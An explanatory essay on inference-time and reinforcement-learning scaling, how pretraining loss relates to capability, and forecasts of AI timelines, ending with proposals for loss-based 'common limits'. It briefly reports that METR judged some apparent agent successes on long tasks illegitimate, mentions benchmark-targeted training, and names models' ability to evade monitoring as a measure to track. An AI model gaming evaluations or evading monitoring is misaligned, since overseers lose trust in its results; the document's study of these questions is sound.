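A model's ability also depends on how much compute it uses after training. Inference-time scaling means improving performance by using more compute when the model answers, either on one long line of reasoning or on many separate attempts.

A model can reason for longer by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. It can consult everything it has already written as it chooses each token, so it can split up a problem, carry a partial result forward, check it and start again if the check fails. Each token takes about two operations per parameter. A 70-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer therefore uses about 1.4 × 10^15 operations, roughly a hundred times as many as the answer alone would take.

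Before reasoning models existed, Andy Jones measured how thinking time trades off against training compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), he trained programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The programs combined a network that suggests moves with a search that looks ahead, so a designer could spend compute on training the network or on searching further during play. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until almost no search was left to remove. As with overtrained language models, which option uses less compute in total depends on how much the program will be used.

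OpenAI brought the idea to language models on a large scale with o1, which it introduced in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). Two charts plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, one against training compute and the other against thinking compute. With compute on a logarithmic scale, accuracy rose along a fairly straight line in both. This relation differs from the power laws for loss, and the lines have to bend before they reach 100%. OpenAI also left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders could estimate the slopes but not how much compute a given accuracy required. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems, while GPT-4o solved 12%.

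### Trying again

The other way to use compute is to sample many independent answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, an open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Across several benchmarks, the logarithm of coverage approached zero roughly as a power law in the number of attempts.

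This seems odd, because a single problem behaves differently. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. At p = 0.1, that chance is 35% after 10 tries and 0.003% after 100.

A benchmark, however, averages over problems of different difficulty. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average failure rate is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

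So 9 tries leave 10% of the problems unsolved, and 99 tries leave 1%. For large k, the unsolved share follows a power law with an exponent of 1, even though each problem's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially with k. The easy problems are solved early, and those still unsolved after k tries mostly have p below about 1/k, so each further try is spent on a harder set of problems.

The exponent depends on how many very hard problems there are. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate falls as k^(−b). With b = 0.3, halving the failure rate takes ten times as many tries. Problems with p exactly zero are never solved, so the failure rate can't fall below their share of all problems.

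The power law describes coverage, which is only useful if someone can recognise the right answer among the attempts. A programmer can run tests, and a mathematician can use a proof checker. Without such a check, one can take the most common answer. But if the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, taking more samples makes this method more likely to pick a wrong answer. On mathematical word problems, Brown and colleagues saw coverage pass 95% with 10,000 samples, while the results from majority voting and learned scoring models levelled off within a few hundred.

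### Reinforcement learning

Large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) also relies mostly on checkable answers. In this later stage of training, the model attempts a problem several times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the choices made in successful attempts more likely. Among other things, the model learns to reach on its first try an answer it used to reach only occasionally. OpenAI trained its o-series models, including o1 and o3, with large-scale RL on chains of thought.

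Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a scaling law for this stage, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They measured the share of held-out problems a model solves, R, and found that it follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The share of the gain still missing is 1/(1 + x^B), where x is C/C_mid. Late in training this is close to x^(−B), so the score approaches its ceiling along a power law, much as loss approaches its floor. With B = 1, the model has made half the gain at C_mid, 90% at nine times that compute and 99% at 99 times.

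Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted the second half well. Many design choices changed only how fast a model approached the ceiling, but others changed the ceiling itself. This makes small-scale comparisons unreliable, because a method that leads early can level off lower. A larger pretrained model passed the smaller model's final score with about a sixth of the RL compute, so pretraining and RL are partly complements.

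*To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of reversal between two popular RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO, in more than 1,200 runs. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going, while GRPO has no critic and compares several attempts at the same problem. With little compute, the critic reduced the number of attempts needed by enough to offset the compute used to train it. At large budgets, GRPO could match PPO with less training compute, though on more complex tasks it needed larger batches to catch up. A developer who chose the algorithm that did better in a small test would often have chosen the wrong one for a large run.

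### Are the returns poor?

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL is an inefficient way to improve a model, partly because it provides so little information per token. In pretraining, every token gives the model information about how to predict better. In RL with a pass-or-fail check, a whole attempt yields at most one bit, and less if the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. Ord estimates that o3 may write a million tokens or more per attempt on tasks that take people about an hour and a half, so training on such tasks would provide less than one bit per million tokens.

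*How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimates from OpenAI's charts that a given gain takes about twice as many orders of magnitude of RL compute as of thinking compute. It also assumes that 1,000 times the thinking compute is worth about 100 times the pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. A factor of 1,000 is three orders of magnitude, so matching that step with RL alone would take six, or a million times as much RL compute.

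The figure of a million is uncertain. At Jones's exchange rate for Hex, 100 times the training compute is worth 15², or 225, times the search, and squaring that gives about 50,000. That is still a very large multiple, but it is 20 times lower than a million. Board games are also not a much firmer basis for the estimate than charts without numbers on their axes.

The information argument has a different weakness, because some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from a web page concerns the wording of that page, whereas one bit about whether a proof works bears directly on the ability the developer wants. Counting bits gives an upper limit on how much RL can teach a model in total, but it doesn't measure how much better the model gets at mathematics.

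Results published in 2026 show that RL has been very effective so far. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's published losses that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other work after pretraining, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

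The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noted in November 2026 that OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. Progress continued at a steady pace after each change. The blogger suggested that both changes mark the arrival of large-scale RL.

These gains are compatible with Ord's view. RL began as a tiny part of the training budget, so developers could multiply it by 10 or 100 without doubling the total. His argument applies once RL takes up a large share of the budget, when multiplying it by ten again would multiply the total by nearly ten. Without published RL budgets for each model, outsiders cannot tell how close companies are to that point. Better algorithms would also change how much RL compute a given gain requires, and Ord's estimate comes from the first generation of reasoning models.

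### Higher ability at the same loss

Pretraining loss misses these gains by construction. Jared Kaplan, the first author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Loss measures the raw pretrained model and does not depend on the RL stage that follows. His comparison uses losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 and a capability index that Anthropic calculates. The Japanese news report oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

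| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both reasoning models. Loss still matters, since GPT-4.5 beats GPT-4o by 10 points and neither is a reasoning model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

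Loss can also fall without a similar gain in ability. The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since early 2026, but two broad capability indexes show no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that this skill can improve while loss barely changes, or lag behind when loss falls. The hypothesis fits the o-series, whose training rewarded productive use of long chains of thought.

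Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated how much models improve without any change in loss. He studied 19 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model on text newer than its training data and corrected for tokenizer differences. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from this loss and the release date.

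At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was about the same for loss measured on code, web pages or other text.

The release date in his formula stands for everything that changed apart from loss, including better RL and longer reasoning but also any training aimed at the benchmarks. Nineteen models is a small sample, and Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, banning further reductions in loss would at most halve the speed of AI progress.

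## The scaling hypothesis and the forecasts of AI timelines

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) treated GPT-3 as evidence that simple networks will become generally intelligent once developers make them large enough and train them on enough varied data. This hypothesis goes well beyond any measured scaling law.

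GPT-3's loss stayed on the predicted line, although Branwen had expected the curve to start bending by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt, even though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. The training run took 3,640 petaflop/s-days and cost an estimated $5 million, so a large company or a government could afford one a hundred times larger.

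The strong form of the hypothesis holds that researchers need only find a design that scales, such as the transformer, and train ever larger versions of it. Sophisticated behaviour would then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. The weak form holds that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, roughly as if rebuilding a mammalian brain, and that scale then makes each piece stronger. Branwen attributed the strong form to OpenAI and the weak form to DeepMind.

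Arithmetic illustrates how an ability could emerge from prediction. A network can at first lower its loss by memorising sums, but the web contains far too many to store. With enough data and training, a compact procedure for adding numbers predicts the text better than a table of answers.

### The last bits of loss

For the main argument, Branwen traces how a model's loss falls during training, measured in bits per character (one nat is 1.44 bits). A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and between 1 and 2 a sample can pass for human writing for a few sentences. Branwen estimates human loss at about 0.7 bits.

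By that stage the remaining mistakes are rare. In one of the essay's examples, a model must choose between "he" and "she" for someone called Janelle. Guessing at random adds one bit of loss, and the sentence has 73 characters, so perfect knowledge of pronouns would lower the loss on it by only 0.014 bits per character. Keeping track of who is dead, or of who is scheming against whom at a dinner, lowers the average loss even less. Branwen concluded that the last fractions of a bit take the most intelligence to remove, because a model can remove them only by learning to reason.

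This is a good argument about where scaling could lead, since a model that predicted every text as well as a person does could replace people in any job that consists of writing. It is much less useful for predicting when particular abilities will appear along the way. A model can also save 0.014 bits by memorising more names and dates, and the average loss would be the same as if it had learned to reason. If reasoning accounts for only a small part of the loss, the curve can stay smooth when reasoning appears, so nobody can use it to predict that point in advance.

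Branwen had doubts too, and wrote that the argument felt like "a magic trick". Branwen worried that learning to reason might take more text than exists, or impossibly large networks. Existing designs might also level off, or a model might go on absorbing facts forever without understanding them more deeply. GPT-3's results convinced Branwen that these worries were mostly unfounded. But Branwen knew of nobody who had quantitatively predicted where GPT-3's abilities would appear, or who could say what the next drop in loss would bring.

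The essay miscalculates GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2. It says that GPT-3 roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. The 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, so it is in bits. The 1.73 comes from OpenAI's formula for GPT-3, 2.57 × 3640^(−0.048), which appears to give nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is ln 10, or about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. Even that figure is approximate, because the two models were tested on different texts. The essay's forecast of 1.24 nats for a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute uses consistent units, but the formula behind it sets no floor on the loss.

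GPT-3's new abilities came with about half the improvement in loss that Branwen thought. This arguably supports the scaling hypothesis, since it means a given improvement in loss brings more ability, but it also shows that the essay tied abilities only loosely to particular losses.

### How a law becomes a date

A scaling law contains no dates. To get one, a forecaster projects how much compute developers will use each year, adjusts for algorithmic progress (better methods that reach the same performance with less compute), and chooses a threshold at which the ability in question should appear. If both trends are steady, the waiting time is

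years = log(T/C₀) / log(g × a)

where T is the threshold, C₀ is the compute of today's largest runs, g is the yearly growth in compute and a is the yearly gain in efficiency. With g = 4 and a = 3, a threshold a million times above today's runs is 5.6 years away.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known forecast of this kind. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knew how much compute it would take to train, so Cotra estimated the threshold from biology in six ways and gave each a weight:

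| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
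| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that none of these would be enough. Cotra used scaling laws in the three horizon anchors. She assumed that the number of training examples grows as about the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, an exponent that the Chinchilla result later suggested was too low. She then multiplied the number of examples by the length of each one and by the computation a brain-sized network performs per second.

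For the other inputs, she assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of the GDP of the richest country. The median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly for two reasons that concern the threshold: she now had a lower bar in mind, and training on short tasks seemed more likely to be enough.

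Critics also attacked the threshold. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, argued that the computation used by a brain or by evolution is almost no guide to how much a differently designed machine will need. The anchors span a wide range. A brain doing 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24, whereas Cotra's estimate for evolution was about 10^41. At her assumed rates of progress, a thousandfold change in the threshold moves the date by nearly eight years, or by more than twelve once spending stops growing. The scaling laws are the best-measured part of the calculation, but they do little to narrow that range.

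### Compute and algorithms in 2026

Compute has grown much faster than Cotra assumed. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year and examined what could limit that growth. Electricity was the tightest constraint. A single data-centre campus might draw 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, while a run spread over several sites could use more. Chip factories might supply the equivalent of about 100 million Nvidia H100 processors (range 20 to 400 million). Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030 if someone was willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Growth can't continue at this pace for long after 2030, so a forecast that relies on it puts much of its probability in the next few years.

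However, the best models don't necessarily come from the largest training runs that developers could afford. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That limit is about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, whereas growth of fourfold a year would have multiplied GPT-4's compute by 64 in three years.

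Estimates of algorithmic progress have risen as well. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, a gain of almost threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) put many benchmarks on a common scale and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. After six years of progress at the sixfold rate, 10^26 operations would achieve what took about 5 × 10^30 with the methods of 2020. At the threefold rate, the equivalent is about 7 × 10^28. Both figures fall in the lower half of Cotra's range.

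A single yearly rate leaves out the fact that some efficiency gains depend on scale. Tom Davidson discussed such gains in November 2026, and Gundlach and colleagues had measured one in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier estimates implied that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested in small experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the total stayed below a hundredfold after they added others whose effects they estimated from the literature. Most of the gap came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, whose loss falls more steeply with compute, so their advantage grows with the size of the run. A forecaster who multiplies compute growth by a fixed efficiency gain therefore attributes some of the benefit of scale to better ideas alone.

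Research also takes compute, because people have to test their ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, ten times the labour, human or AI, makes progress 3.5 times faster. The exponents are guesses, but it is hard to doubt that progress depends on compute. If power or money ran short, algorithmic progress would probably slow too.

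When compute grows fourfold and efficiency sixfold a year, a thousandfold error in the threshold moves the date by only 2.2 years. Uncertainty about the threshold is therefore a weaker objection to Cotra's method while both trends last, but it regains its full strength when they slow down.

### Forecasting from task lengths

Some forecasters extrapolate AI ability directly rather than from compute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. In January, METR (2026) calculated that this length had doubled every 196 days over the whole period measured, and every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours, and the doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days.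 The newest models had no published horizon as of October. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports the update's doubling time as about 3.6 months.

Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings. Counting from February 2026, that would take until early 2030 at the long-run rate, autumn 2028 with a doubling time of 129 days, and spring 2028 with a doubling time of 3.6 months. These dates are much closer together than those from Cotra's anchors.

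These forecasts, though, depend on how well the benchmark represents real work. Metavert notes that METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings and would delay the dates above by 1.5 to 2.7 years, but Naam finds that the gap is widening.

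The shape of the trend is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight types of curve on four measures of ability. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and the best fit was a separate line for reasoning models, two to three times steeper than the line for other models. Several curves that keep accelerating fitted individual measures about as well, and they diverge quickly beyond the data.

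Expert forecasts still span decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert expects AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it does so this century. *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) covers a narrower milestone, AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery, which 91% of responding Anthropic staff expected by 2030.

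### OpenAI's loss series

Until recently, outsiders had little way to check how abilities had tracked loss at the leading companies. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on OpenAI's internal code. KIberblick lists the main figures and the abilities Pachocki connects with them. The third column below is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the right tokens.

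| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Probability of the right token | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful chains of thought |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Major results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in five or six months. At the old rate, it would take about three years. The timing therefore depends on whether the acceleration is real and will last.

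Toby Ord worries that the bend in 2026 is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that. Loss per token depends on how much text each token covers, so an uncorrected change would shift the figures for every later model relative to the first two. This would not explain a bend in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

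*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a more ordinary explanation for the steep stretch. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the fast progress is partly catch-up and should slow once the backlog is gone. The loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year over the four years since late 2022, which would put the window roughly a year away. That average seems a better basis for a forecast than nine months of unusually fast progress.

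The series doesn't test the scaling laws either. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes it as evidence that pretraining still works, but would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If OpenAI suddenly used more compute, the loss could drop sharply over time while still following the old power law. More code in the training data could also lower the loss on code without a similar gain elsewhere.

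### Limits set by loss

Pachocki proposes slowing AI development through "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would agree not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their chains of thought. Loss has remained usable for years, whereas benchmarks become less useful as models approach full marks.

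Companies cannot compare their raw loss figures, though. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer splits words into more pieces, which lowers the loss per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would fix this. Zach Stein-Perlman objected in reply that a developer could still deliberately raise a model's measured loss while barely reducing the abilities that matter.

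Kaplan's objection is more serious. According to oaoage, he warns that limiting pretraining loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The limit would not restrict reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress at fixed loss. Anthropic proposes tracking several measures instead, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

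A limit at a particular loss would also be easier to justify if someone could say what models would be able to do beyond it. Branwen asked in 2020 what each further drop in loss would bring, and Yudkowsky, looking at OpenAI's chart six years later, wrote that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Branwen did get one ability right. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) named mathematics as a possible surprise and suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden jump. But Branwen based that guess on progress in coding, step-by-step reasoning and search, and did not say at what loss the jump would come. Pachocki expects transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and adds that researchers may not be testing for them today.
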